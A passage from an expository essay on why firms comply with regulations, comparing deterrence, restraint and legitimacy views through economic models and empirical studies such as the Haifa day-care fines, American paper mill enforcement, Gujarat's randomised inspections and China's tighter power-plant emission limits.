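c(s) ≤ p(e) × l

where c(s) is the cost of meeting the standard, p(e) is the chance of detection when the government spends e on enforcement, and l is the largest penalty it can impose. Each improvement in the standard costs firms more than the last, and each extra unit of spending adds less to the chance of detection. The enforcement bill therefore grows faster and faster as the law becomes stricter. A richer country can afford a stricter law, and a government that wants the best for its citizens should choose a milder one if its officials are corrupt.

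Corruption has this effect because bribes weaken deterrence. If inspectors in the 100-firm example took a bribe of 40 instead of imposing the fine of 80, evading would cost 7 rather than 11, and the strictest standard that all the firms would obey would fall from 5.5 to 3.5.

Immordino and Pagano compared environmental rules across countries and found stricter standards where incomes were higher and corruption was lower. This fits their model of a benevolent government. It counts against the "tollbooth view", which holds that officials make rules to collect bribes and so predicts stricter rules in corrupt countries. The correlation is only modest support, since people in rich countries may want cleaner air and water. Kanbur and Ronconi also found that countries with more stringent labour laws tend to enforce them less, so governments don't seem to follow the advice consistently.

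### When the best policy tolerates breaches

Most versions of the restraint view treat widespread breach as a sign that the rule is too strict. Arguedas asks whether a regulator that has to pay for both inspections and sanctions should aim for compliance at all. In her model, it should if

(m + tF₀) × f″(0) / f′(0) ≤ t × f′(0)

Here m is the cost of an inspection, t is the cost to society of collecting each unit of fines, and F₀ is the fixed part of the penalty. The rest of the penalty, f, grows with the breach; f′(0) is its slope at a breach of zero, and f″(0) is how quickly that slope increases there. The left side is what the regulator saves if it tightens the standard slightly and inspects less often, keeping pollution the same. The right side is the extra cost of the sanctions that follow. Compliance is the better aim when inspections are cheap compared with sanctions and the penalty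 doesn't steepen much with the size of the breach.

Otherwise the regulator may do better with a standard that it doesn't expect the firm to meet. A stricter standard makes every breach larger and so increases the fine, which lets the regulator achieve the same level of pollution with fewer inspections. If fines cost nothing to collect and grow steeply enough, the best standard in the model is zero pollution. The firm always breaks this standard, but the fines keep its pollution down to the level the regulator wants, so the number of violations is a poor measure of whether the policy works.

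The regulator no longer has a reason to tolerate breaches if it can also design the penalty. Arguedas shows that the cheapest policy then induces compliance, with a fine proportional to the breach and a standard somewhat milder than the one the regulator would choose if inspections were free. This is a kind of restraint, but only because inspections cost money. Her model has only one firm, so there are no high-cost firms to drop out.

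### Severe statutes that agencies leave unused

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a political version of the argument in *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990). One of his paradoxes is that overregulation produces underregulation. A legislature passes a severe statute, and the agency that administers it sees that applying it literally would impose enormous costs. The agency then issues few rules or doesn't enforce those it has, so firms don't need to evade anything. Another paradox is that strict rules for new risks can prolong old ones. If new plants must meet much tougher limits than existing ones, for example, owners have a reason to keep the old plants running.

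Mendeloff's *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* had described the same pattern in 1981. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to set limits on hazardous air pollutants that would protect health "with an ample margin of safety", regardless of cost. For substances that cause cancer, this might have meant allowing no exposure. Eleven years later the agency had regulated four pollutants and was still studying dozens. It took almost three years to set a standard for vinyl chloride after scientists discovered that it caused cancer in humans. According to the lawyer David Doniger, whom Mendeloff cites, the agency didn't want to defy the statute or close down the industries involved.

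Strict rules also take longer to make. OSHA typically sought the strictest standard that would survive in court, so it had to gather more evidence for each one and then defend it against lawsuits. The only major OSHA rule that industry had not challenged was a 1977 standard for the chemical acrylonitrile, which was less strict than was technically feasible. Some of the standards were also expensive. Mendeloff cites an estimate that the arsenic standard cost $20.2 million for each cancer death it averted, and Viscusi's 1986 article gives almost $70 million per life saved.

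This doesn't prove that milder statutes would have protected more. Mendeloff admits that the evidence for his historical claim is much weaker than the reasoning behind it, and he lists other causes of delay, including a shortage of good staff and the temptation to wait for better information. He also doubts that the two sides would agree to trade stricter rules for more rules. Industry has little reason to accept many mild rules in place of a few strict ones if it can oppose new rules altogether, and labour and environmental groups may not trust a promise of bigger budgets in return for weaker wording. A legislature that softens a severe statute could therefore get milder rules without getting more of them.

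### Milder rules or stronger enforcement?

The restraint view favours a milder standard only where enforcement cannot be raised. In the 100-firm example, relaxing the standard from 8 to 5 prevents another 100 units. But if the regulator could increase the chance of detection to 0.3, evading would cost 27, and all the firms would obey even a standard of 12, which costs the high-cost firms 24. A rule that used to prevent nothing would then prevent 1,200 units, for 20 more inspections a year. (This assumes, as before, that firms can't respond by hiding their breaches better.)

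In an article on environmental regulation, Viscusi (2023) calls for much greater sanctions than the law permits, so that fines match the harm noncompliance causes. This is consistent with the 1979 argument, which was about what to do when such sanctions aren't available.

Before relaxing a standard on these grounds, a regulator needs to know how its penalties vary with the size of a breach and how many firms are close to giving up on compliance. It can only estimate the number of firms, and they may exaggerate their costs to get a milder rule. The regulator should also ask why enforcement is weak. If an industry has lobbied against hiring inspectors, its poor compliance is a bad reason to give it a milder rule. Chinese power plants, which had to meet much tighter pollution limits from 2014, offer a more direct test than any of these models.

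## The legitimacy view: firms obey rules they accept as fair

The deterrence and restraint views both assume that a firm obeys a rule only if obeying costs less than evading. On the legitimacy view, people mostly obey because they consider the authority legitimate, meaning it is entitled to make the rule and ought to be obeyed. People who stop believing this may resist even a rule that costs them little.

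In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that legitimacy explains compliance better than fear of punishment does. He also argued that legitimacy depends less on whether people get the outcome they want than on how fairly the authority makes its decisions, which psychologists call procedural justice. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), Tyler writes that people want a chance to state their case, neutral and consistent decisions with reasons, courteous treatment, and officials whose motives they can trust. A company that loses an argument with its regulator may therefore still accept the ruling if the officials listened and explained their decision.

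### Tyler's Chicago study

The book's evidence comes from a telephone survey of 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents in the spring of 1984. Tyler asked them how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. He also asked how likely they thought they were to get caught, whether they considered each offence wrong, and how far they felt obliged to obey the police and courts. A year later he again interviewed 804 of them, chosen at random, so he could compare changes in their attitudes with changes in their behaviour.

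To study fair procedure, Tyler looked at people who had dealt with the police or courts and had something at stake. There were 652 of them in the first round and 291 in the second, according to *Understanding Legal Compliance*, Hamilton's (1991) review of the book. Personal morality and legitimacy had the most influence on whether people obeyed. He concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals.

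Legitimacy may matter even more for technical regulation, where moral instincts offer little guidance. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler notes that some Americans see nothing wrong with copying software or ignoring parking laws. People are even less likely to have moral convictions about how much solvent paint should contain. A manufacturer that obeys a solvent limit for reasons other than fear probably does so because its managers trust whoever set the limit.

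Hamilton admired the study but warned that other statistical models might fit the same answers equally well. The results from the repeat interviews most needed replication, because they relied on the most complex models and the smallest samples. The people in the survey also reported their own offences, and someone who often breaks the law may find it comfortable to believe that the police don't deserve obedience. Tyler writes that later research on police, courts and everyday laws has widely replicated the main finding, but neither that research nor the original study is evidence about companies.

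### Strict rules and pointless rules

In the legitimacy view, stringency is secondary because it is a matter of cost. Firms may accept an expensive rule if they can see its purpose and had a fair hearing when the regulator wrote it. A rule that looks pointless can cause lasting resentment even if it costs little to follow.

The political scientists Bardach and Kagan (1981) studied this resentment in *Going by the Book*, for which they interviewed executives, agency officials and inspectors. They call a requirement unreasonable if complying would not bring the intended benefit, would clearly cost more than the benefit is worth, or would cost much more than another measure that achieves the same thing. A rule that is worthwhile across the economy can still be unreasonable in a particular building. They call this "site-level" unreasonableness and argue that it causes almost all the complaints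 about protective regulation.

One of their cases is a safety director at an aluminium manufacturer, whom they call Al Schaefer. OSHA inspectors visited the company's plants 30 to 50 times a year and issued an average of 225 citations. At one smelter they demanded rear exits in the workers' lunchrooms, under a rule meant for public gathering places such as restaurants. The inspectors reasoned that molten metal might spill into the side corridors and start a fire, trapping the people inside. Schaefer answered that nothing like this had come close to happening in 15 years, and that a wooden door was the only thing there that could burn. Exits for ten lunchrooms would cost $60,000, which he called "a total misapplication of resources" because he could have spent the money on more serious dangers.

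The company had paid only $25,000 in fines over seven years, or about $16 per citation, so the fines are unlikely to explain his anger. A union safety officer and others said he had a strong safety programme. He objected to inspectors who enforced standards without asking which risks mattered most in the plant.

Bardach and Kagan wrote the reply an OSHA official might have given, though they didn't investigate the details of the dispute. The official would say that the agency oversees almost five million workplaces and can't write a separate rule for each, and that a company that protects its workers equally well by other means can apply for an exemption. The official would also argue that inspectors who could waive rules on the spot would be exposed to bribery and intimidation, and that if mistakes are unavoidable, they should be on the side of safety. Bardach and Kagan think Schaefer and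 the official are both right.

They nevertheless recommend giving inspectors some discretion. In their view, excessive regulation comes from officials' caution rather than zeal, because an official who follows the rules to the letter stays out of trouble. They also describe a ratchet effect, in which agencies find it much easier to add rules than to remove them. Katzmann (1983), reviewing the book in *Political Science Quarterly*, wanted more data on how often site-level unreasonableness occurs, and noted that some apparent unreasonableness may be unavoidable when pursuing social goals. Interviews with executives are a weak guide to how common it is, since people remember their worst inspection better than those that went smoothly.

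### What resentful firms do

The mildest response to a regulator that seems unfair is to stop helping it. Tyler argues that people who regard the authorities as legitimate do more than obey, for instance by reporting crimes and serving on juries. A company might similarly tell an inspector about a hazard that no rule covers, or share the results of its own tests. A company that feels badly treated can stop doing this without breaking any law, so no fine can prevent it. The loss could be serious for a regulator that knows much less about the technology than the firms do.

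A more hostile reaction is to break the rules more often. In *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993), the criminologist Lawrence Sherman tried to explain why the same punishment deters some offenders, makes others worse and has no effect on the rest. He argued that punishment provokes defiance when offenders consider it unfair, have weak ties to the authority or the community it represents, feel condemned as people rather than for what they did, and refuse to feel ashamed. They may consider the punishment unfair because the official was disrespectful or because the penalty was arbitrary, excessive or discriminatory.

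Sherman drew partly on experiments in which American police responded to domestic violence with either an arrest or something milder, such as a warning. In several cities, arrest seemed to reduce further violence by men who had jobs and increase it among men who did not. Company managers are in a very different situation. A manager with a good record who is cited for something trivial may well consider it unfair and feel no shame, but he usually has strong ties to his community and a career to protect, which should make defiance less likely. If the theory applies to companies, defiance should occur mainly in industries that already regard the regulator as an enemy.

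Firms can also obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called this "creative compliance" in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). Before 1989, for example, British companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts in their group accounts, and the law defined a subsidiary by majority ownership of its shares or control over who sat on its board. A company could own exactly half the shares of another firm, appoint half its directors, and give those directors extra votes. It then controlled the firm but could keep the firm's debts out of the group accounts, because the firm was not legally a subsidiary.

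More detailed rules may not help, since advisers can learn from each new definition exactly what to avoid. McBarnet and Whelan saw more promise in broad principles, such as a duty to give a true and fair view of the company's finances. But they warned that firms would press for guidance on what a principle meant, and that this guidance would become another set of rules to get round.

Creative compliance fits the legitimacy view less well than the other two responses do. A finance director who thinks a rule is silly will feel freer to get round it, but hiding debt from investors is profitable whether or not he resents the rule. Firms' behaviour suggests that they care about more than cost only when they work hard to escape a rule that costs little to follow, or ignore easy ways round one that costs a lot.

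### When a fine becomes a price

Tyler and Mentovich (2023) warn in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* that the threat of penalties can undermine people's own commitment to rules. Economists call this crowding out, and their best-known evidence for it comes from day-care centres.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly selected centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more, and removed it at the start of week 17. The other four never had a fine.

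| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a favour and tried not to abuse it, but the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. This was cheap compared with hiring a babysitter, who earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour in Israel.

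The researchers' other explanation relies only on self-interest. The contract between parents and centres didn't mention lateness, so parents may have worried that a centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel the child. Once there was a fine, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear. Selfish parents would then come late more often, and they would have no reason to stop when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation. The second is compatible with Becker's theory, because the fine would have lowered the penalty parents expected.

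*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a follow-up by the same researchers, recorded each family separately and again found that lateness rose with the fine and rose further after the fine ended. Families who had often been late before the fine increased their lateness the most. This doesn't quite fit the idea that the fine destroyed a sense of duty, since these families had presumably felt that duty least.

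In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced a fine for late parents at its 32 children's centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late arrivals fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had included parents in the working group that designed the fine, and had justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff rather than by the money it cost. Both steps are consistent with procedural justice. But the town also used deterrence, since the fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Two years of figures from one town can't show whether fairness or deterrence reduced lateness.

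People also differ in how they react. *Fee vs Fine* reports an experiment in which participants could take money, and compares a fee paid beforehand with an equal fine imposed afterwards. Some participants took more when they faced a penalty, and others stopped taking any. The fee significantly reduced the total taken, but the fine did not. This result doesn't fit the idea that a fine does harm by turning an obligation into a purchase, because the fee looks more like a price and so should have done worse.

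The example of the 100 firms shows how crowding out could affect a regulator. With a standard of 8 units and a detection chance of 0.1, a high-cost firm pays 16 to comply and 11 to evade. Suppose the managers of these firms respect the regulator enough to give up 6 rather than break the rule. Adding that 6 to the cost of evading makes 17, so they comply, and the 100 firms prevent 800 units of harm. The regulator then raises the chance of detection to 0.15, but its inspectors are so hostile that the managers lose their goodwill. Evading now costs 15, which is less than complying, so the high-cost firms stop complying and the rule prevents only 400 units of harm. At a chance of 0.3 they would comply again, but resentfully. Crowding out is therefore most dangerous when enforcement is strict enough to offend managers but too weak to deter them.

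### Persuasion first, punishment later

If punishment can destroy goodwill, a regulator might prefer to use it sparingly. The best-known proposal for doing so comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where the regulator handles most cases, officials explain the rule and try to persuade the firm to follow it. If that fails, they send a warning, then seek civil penalties, then criminal ones. At the top, they suspend or revoke the firm's licence to operate. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

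The pyramid is meant for regulators who can't tell in advance which managers want to obey and which will exploit any leniency. Punishing everyone first would alienate the willing managers, while relying on persuasion alone would let the others do as they liked. By starting with persuasion, the regulator learns which kind of manager it is facing.

In Harrington's model of targeted inspection, the regulator also treats firms according to their record, but the firms respond only to costs. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the order of the steps mattered too, because a firm that has had a fair chance to put things right is more likely to accept a later punishment as deserved. They still wanted the severest penalties to be available, since persuasion works better when both sides know what could follow. A regulator that can impose only small fines lacks the severe penalties at the top of their pyramid.

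If the regulator starts with persuasion, a firm that cares only about profit could break the rule until the first warning and obey afterwards. That might be tolerable when the breach is a late tax form but not when it causes a chemical explosion, so persuasion is a poor first response where a single breach can do great and irreversible damage. Starting with persuasion is also in some tension with Tyler's idea of fairness. The regulator may treat two firms that commit the same breach differently because one was more polite, and the other could reasonably complain that the regulator wasn't neutral.

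*In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite 2016) discusses Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues' review of research on deterring corporate crime. They found that single measures had little or no effect on offending, while combinations of measures reduced it. Braithwaite accepts the finding but says it is still unclear how best to combine punishment with persuasion. The finding also doesn't prove that persuasion should come first.

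Punishment may do less damage to legitimacy if officials impose it fairly. Tyler cites a policing experiment that sent many extra officers, trained in procedural justice, into high-crime areas. Crime fell and residents' view of the police improved. If regulators could do the same, they could inspect more firms without losing the firms' goodwill.

### Can a company feel obliged to obey?

Critics of the legitimacy view object that a company has no conscience and exists to make money for its owners. A high-cost firm that obeys out of duty spends more than a rival that evades, so the rival can undercut it. Even if most managers start out honest, the honest firms may lose customers until evaders dominate the industry. Tyler's own summary of the research gives the critics some support, because it includes the finding that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes, and a firm that fails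 to buy a filter has an obvious economic motive.

But managers, engineers and compliance staff make a company's decisions, and they bring their own sense of fairness to work. Schaefer didn't own the aluminium company. He complained about the lunchroom exits because, as a safety professional, he wanted to spend the money on other risks. Bardach and Kagan would expect someone like him to report more problems to an inspector he respected than to one he didn't.

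The reply has limits because owners and senior executives choose whom to hire and promote, and can replace a safety director who costs too much. Tyler describes a study he did with Steven Blader in which both incentives and sanctions affected whether employees followed rules. Employers can also use incentives and sanctions to encourage staff to break the law.

But employees' views can matter even in a firm whose owners care only about profit. Hiding a breach usually takes several people, and those who think the rule is fair may refuse to help, or tell the regulator. If this raised the chance of detection in the example from 0.1 to 0.17, evading would cost a high-cost firm 16.6, and complying would be cheaper. If the staff thought the rule was absurd, the firm could expect them to stay silent. Legitimacy would then affect compliance by changing the expected penalty, and a survey of only the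 owners' attitudes would not detect this.

Honest firms can ask the government to inspect their rivals. *Going by the Book* describes established companies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries that wanted official inspection to discipline or drive out competitors whose unsafe goods were damaging customers' trust. In 1895, California authorised a dairy bureau with close ties to the producers' association to inspect dairies and order improvements. These companies may have been protecting their profits as much as the public. Even so, willing managers will find it easier to obey if they know their competitors can't gain by cheating, so legitimacy may itself depend on enforcement. To separate the effects of legitimacy and enforcement, researchers have to ask the same managers what penalties they expect and how fairly they think the regulator treats them.

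## Penalties or perceived fairness: what the compliance studies show

Companies rarely let researchers watch them decide whether to obey a rule, so most tests of the deterrence and legitimacy views compare enforcement with recorded violations or ask managers what they would do. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviews 106 such studies, found by running 69 search terms through 41 databases and other sources. Simpson and colleagues wrote the review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policies.

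The table gives their averages for offending by companies, from studies that did not follow the firms over time. A positive number means less offending where the measure was present or stronger. For studies that compared two groups of firms, the average is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. For the others, it is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Type of study | Studies | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
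|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Group comparison | 5 | 0.02 | Borderline |
| Punitive sanctions | Group comparison | 5 | 0.20 | No |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | No |
| Regulatory policy | Group comparison | 8 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | No |
| Several measures in one score | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | Yes |

Punitive sanctions, such as fines and prosecutions, had no significant effect, but the averages are very uncertain. For the five group comparisons, the margin of error runs from a large increase in offending to a large decrease. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, nevertheless rates deterrence as "Ineffective" against corporate crime. That seems too harsh, because the rating reflects the 18 studies of regulatory policy with no significant effect but not the eight with a large one. Simpson and colleagues also overlook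 those eight in their conclusions. The term "regulatory policy" covers things as different as inspections, an agency's budget and staff, and even a lack of stringency, so the two sets of studies may have measured different things.

The review that Braithwaite discussed, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Apart from combinations of measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and not in every type of study. The researchers suggest regular inspections with some cooperation or education. In support of inspections, Braithwaite cites research outside the review that links them to fewer workplace injuries and accidents. He considers this more important than a fall in recorded offences, because the purpose of safety law is to prevent injuries.

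The result for combinations is weaker support for mixing punishment with persuasion than it appears. The 2014 review counted a study as a combination if its researchers had merged several measures into one score, for example managers' answers about the likelihood of prosecution and of inspection, which are both threats. If the 2016 analysis used the same definition, the finding may partly mean that deterrence is easier to detect when researchers measure more of it. The effect is also small, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in offending.

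### Why inspections can look useless

Inspectors tend to go where they expect to find breaches, which can make useful inspections look harmful. Suppose that without inspections, clean factories would break a pollution limit in 6 months out of 100 and dirty factories in 30. Each visit per year lowers either figure by 2. The regulator visits clean factories once a year and dirty ones five times, so the figures fall to 4 and 20. A researcher comparing the two groups will find that the heavily inspected factories break the limit five times as often, even though every visit reduced breaches.

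Official records have a further problem, which Heyes noted, because a regulator that inspects more also finds more breaches. Simpson and colleagues give this as a possible reason why they found weaker deterrent effects in studies based on official records than in studies based on self-reports.

Either problem could explain an odd result in the Campbell review: stronger regulatory policy went with significantly less financial crime by companies but significantly more environmental crime. Simpson and colleagues wonder whether regulation might provoke companies into defiance past some tipping point, but they call this conjecture. A more ordinary explanation is the way regulators choose their targets. In *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) studied American paper mills in the 1980s and found that, once they allowed for this choice, more enforcement went with more compliance,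 as expected. Mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

Weak study designs can also exaggerate deterrence. In the Campbell review, studies of punishment found stronger effects when they used neither experiments nor statistical controls. For example, prosecution often brings bad publicity, and a simple comparison includes the effect of that publicity in the estimated effect of punishment.

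### Fines at American paper mills

Large American pulp and paper mills must report their own discharges every month, so a violation can appear in the record even if nobody inspects. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) used reports from 217 mills between 1988 and 1996 to study what happened after a regulator imposed a fine.

Regulators inspected each mill about once a year on average. Over the nine years, they recorded 423 violations of the limits on two common pollutants and imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000 each. This works out to about $2,700 per violation, which seems small for a large mill, yet only about 2 percent of mills were in violation in an average month. The Harrington paradox therefore also appears in an industry where the compliance figures don't depend on how often inspectors visit.

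Fines were few, but in the year after a regulator fined one mill, the chance of a violation across the whole state fell by about two-thirds. Mills that had only seen a neighbour fined improved almost as much as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward conclude that a fine works mainly through the regulator's reputation, because every mill in the state learns that violations can be expensive. In the second year, the reduction in violations shrank to about 27 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

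Regulators didn't impose fines at random, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. A state that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in other ways. Fines also follow violations, and a mill that has had a bad few months may improve even without a fine. This second possibility is less of a worry, because bad spells usually faded within about three months, while fines came more than five months after the violation on average.

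A mill might also respond to a fine by reporting less pollution instead of releasing less. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference, even in the year after a fine. Employees who falsify reports can go to prison, so they have a strong reason to be honest. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand, and the researchers admit they could not have detected a mill that quickly cleaned up for the visit.

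Inspections seemed to increase violations until Shimshack and Ward corrected for targeting, using the inspection rate at other mills in the same state and month. When a regulator inspects more mills overall, perhaps because it has more staff, each mill is more likely to be inspected for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. After this correction, an extra inspection reduced violations over the following year, but by much less than an extra fine did.

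Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, though there were only 44 of them, so a modest effect could have been missed. But the result is plausible, because a mill might ignore a warning from a regulator that imposed one fine for every 18 violations, and it is consistent with Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

The study is less informative about whether the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity, because its measure of a fine's size counts a year without fines as zero and so mostly captures whether there was a fine at all. With this measure, Shimshack and Ward estimated that a fine 1 percent larger reduced violations by a further 0.11 percent, so doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7 percent. Taken at face value, this suggests that the existence of a fine matters much more than its size. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental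 enforcement, makes the related criticism that several earlier researchers, including Shimshack and Ward, had estimated the effects of certainty and severity separately but none had formally compared them.

The results may not apply to small businesses. Shimshack and Ward included only major dischargers, and even among these, smaller mills violated their limits more often. A regulator's reputation can only deter firms that hear about its fines and believe they could be fined too.

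### Extra inspections in Gujarat

Choosing targets at random would remove the problem of targeting, and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat agreed to do this for part of its work. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment. Gujarat already had strict limits on pollution, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its utilities, but it had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as required.

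The experiment covered 960 heavily polluting plants, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. The researchers randomly selected 481 plants for extra inspections. Each of these received at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator treated the other 479 as usual.

The selected plants received more than twice as many inspections as the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were also more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet the plants' compliance rose only slightly.

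Duflo and colleagues think the reason is poor targeting. They found that when the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. It also reserved costly penalties largely for extreme polluters. The random visits found fewer of these polluters, so by the researchers' estimate the average inspection cost a plant in the selected group only about half as much as one in the comparison group.

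All of this is consistent with deterrence theory, because extra inspections don't make evading more expensive if they lead to no penalty. If the regulator in the 100-firm example doubled the chance of a visit to 0.2 but fined only half the violators it found, evading would still cost 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 + 3 = 11 on average, and the high-cost firms would still evade. At the American mills, by contrast, fines became more likely or at least more visible.

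Duflo and colleagues also used their data to build a model of the regulator's behaviour. In the model, inspections that the regulator assigns reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This agrees with Garvie and Keeler's argument for treating firms unequally, though the figure is simulated rather than measured directly in the experiment. The regulator achieved this despite poor information about which plants polluted most, and the researchers expect better monitoring to reduce emissions further.

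Targeting can conflict with the neutral treatment that Tyler considers part of fair procedure. Shimshack and Ward report that a US Supreme Court ruling required the federal Environmental Protection Agency to select plants by neutral criteria, such as location and the time since the last visit. A regulator that follows such a rule strictly cannot make full use of what it knows, but it may keep the goodwill of firms that would resent being singled out. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the paper mill study measured goodwill.

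### What people say about fairness

Most studies that measure perceived fairness are of individuals rather than companies. *Nurturing regulatory compliance* (Murphy, Tyler and Curtis, 2009) used surveys about taxation, social security and law enforcement, and found that fair procedure mattered more for compliance among people who questioned the law's legitimacy than among those who accepted it. If companies respond similarly, a regulator gains most from listening and explaining when its rule is unpopular, which is also when inspectors may be least inclined to do so.

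Of these groups, taxpayers are the most like firms, because they save money by not complying and often have advisers. *Regulating more effectively* (Murphy) describes middle-income taxpayers who used aggressive planning schemes, many of which fell in the grey area between avoidance and evasion. *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice* (Murphy, 2016) later surveyed tax offenders repeatedly and concluded that fair procedure can promote compliance. Repeated surveys make it easier to tell whether the attitude came before the behaviour. But the offenders reported their own compliance, and people who are still cheating have a reason to lie.

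For companies, much of the evidence comes from interviews and case studies. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) write that this research contains many accounts of managers whose sense of unfair treatment weakened their firm's commitment to comply. Such accounts show that resentment exists, but a manager who has already decided to cut corners may also complain about the inspector to justify that decision.

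Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, summarise work by Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan on how enforcement affects firms that mostly obey the rules. Enforcement reminds these firms' managers to check policies and equipment, and reassures them that rivals can't gain by cheating. The mills that improved after a neighbour's fine may have been responding to this reminder and reassurance rather than to a greater fear of fines. Shimshack and Ward's data can't distinguish between these explanations, though the difference may not matter to a regulator that wants cleaner rivers.

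Rorie and colleagues also ran their own test in 2008 and 2009, inviting thousands of American environmental professionals to read short fictional stories about a manager and say how likely they would be to act as the manager did. The manager either ignored an official order to comply, broke the labelling rules for hazardous waste, or released a toxic substance into a local waterway far above the permitted level. Respondents also answered eight questions about legitimacy and fairness, such as whether people should obey a law they think is wrong and whether regulators should let people defend themselves.

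Those who felt more strongly that people should obey the law were less willing to ignore the order, but no less willing to commit the other two offences. Eight questions and three offences gave 24 possible links, of which about one would be statistically significant by chance. Three were significant, all in the story about the order. Rorie and colleagues infer that fairness matters when managers deal directly with a regulator. That is plausible, but it rests on one story, which also differed from the others in ways besides the contact with officials.

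Expected penalties explained the responses no better. Respondents who thought the formal penalties were more severe were less willing to release the toxic substance, but perceived severity made no significant difference to the other offences. The perceived chance of a penalty did not significantly affect willingness to commit any of the offences. Across the three stories combined, people were more willing to offend if a supervisor asked them to and less willing if they thought the offence could endanger human life. The effect of the supervisor's request supports critics who doubt that honest employees can keep a firm honest when its senior managers want to cheat.

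Only 12 percent of those who could have received the invitation took part, and people who ignore surveys about environmental law may also take the law less seriously. The fairness questions were about how regulators should behave, not how they had treated the respondent. Two people who believed in fair hearings would give the same answers even if one had always received them and the other never had. So the survey tested whether people who value fairness offend less, which is not quite what Tyler claims.

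### How strict were the rules?

None of these tests shows what happens when a rule becomes stricter. Shimshack and Ward measured whether each mill met its own permit, but not whether tighter permits led to more violations. In Gujarat, both groups of plants faced the same strict limits. The surveys covered authorities and obligations, but not how much a rule cost to obey.

The studies of laws in the Campbell review come closest, but they mostly concern whether a law exists, not how strict it is. The average effect on companies was tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations. Simpson and colleagues list a 2007 article by Dietrich Earnhart on how permitted discharge limits affect compliance, but their averages combine such work with research on inspections and budgets. They also write that areas with more stringent regulation seemed to have slightly more offending, but chance could explain this result.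 Nor can it show whether demanding rules backfire, because their definition of regulatory policy mixes demanding rules with active enforcement.

The deterrence view therefore has the strongest evidence about companies, chiefly from fines that other firms could see. It does not yet explain why so many mills complied when fines were so rare. The legitimacy view offers a possible explanation, but its best support comes from individuals who reported their own behaviour. The evidence on the restraint view concerns only how much enforcement a regulator can achieve. Doubling inspections accomplished little in Gujarat, which suggests that weak enforcement can be hard to fix, while the evidence from the paper mills suggests that a few more fines might be enough. Testing whether strictness itself leads to evasion would require a rule that became much stricter while enforcement stayed roughly the same,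 and a measure of pollution that doesn't come from the polluters.

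## Do strict limits change what firms do, or only what they report?

In July 2014, China lowered the limit on sulphur dioxide from existing coal-fired power plants, and lowered it much further in some regions than in others. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from the plants' own monitors with NASA satellite measurements. This comes closer than the mill and inspection studies to testing whether strictness itself leads to evasion, because plants of the same kind faced two levels of strictness from the same date, and their managers could not alter the satellite data.

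The old limit was 400 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. The new limit was 200 in most of the country and 50 in "key regions", 47 heavily populated and polluted cities mainly around Beijing and in the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas. From the end of 2013, more than 14,000 Chinese firms also had to publish hourly readings from automatic monitors. Karplus and colleagues collected these readings for 256 power plants in four provinces, from November 2013 to July 2016. Across all the plants, the reported concentration fell by 13.9 percent after the deadline.

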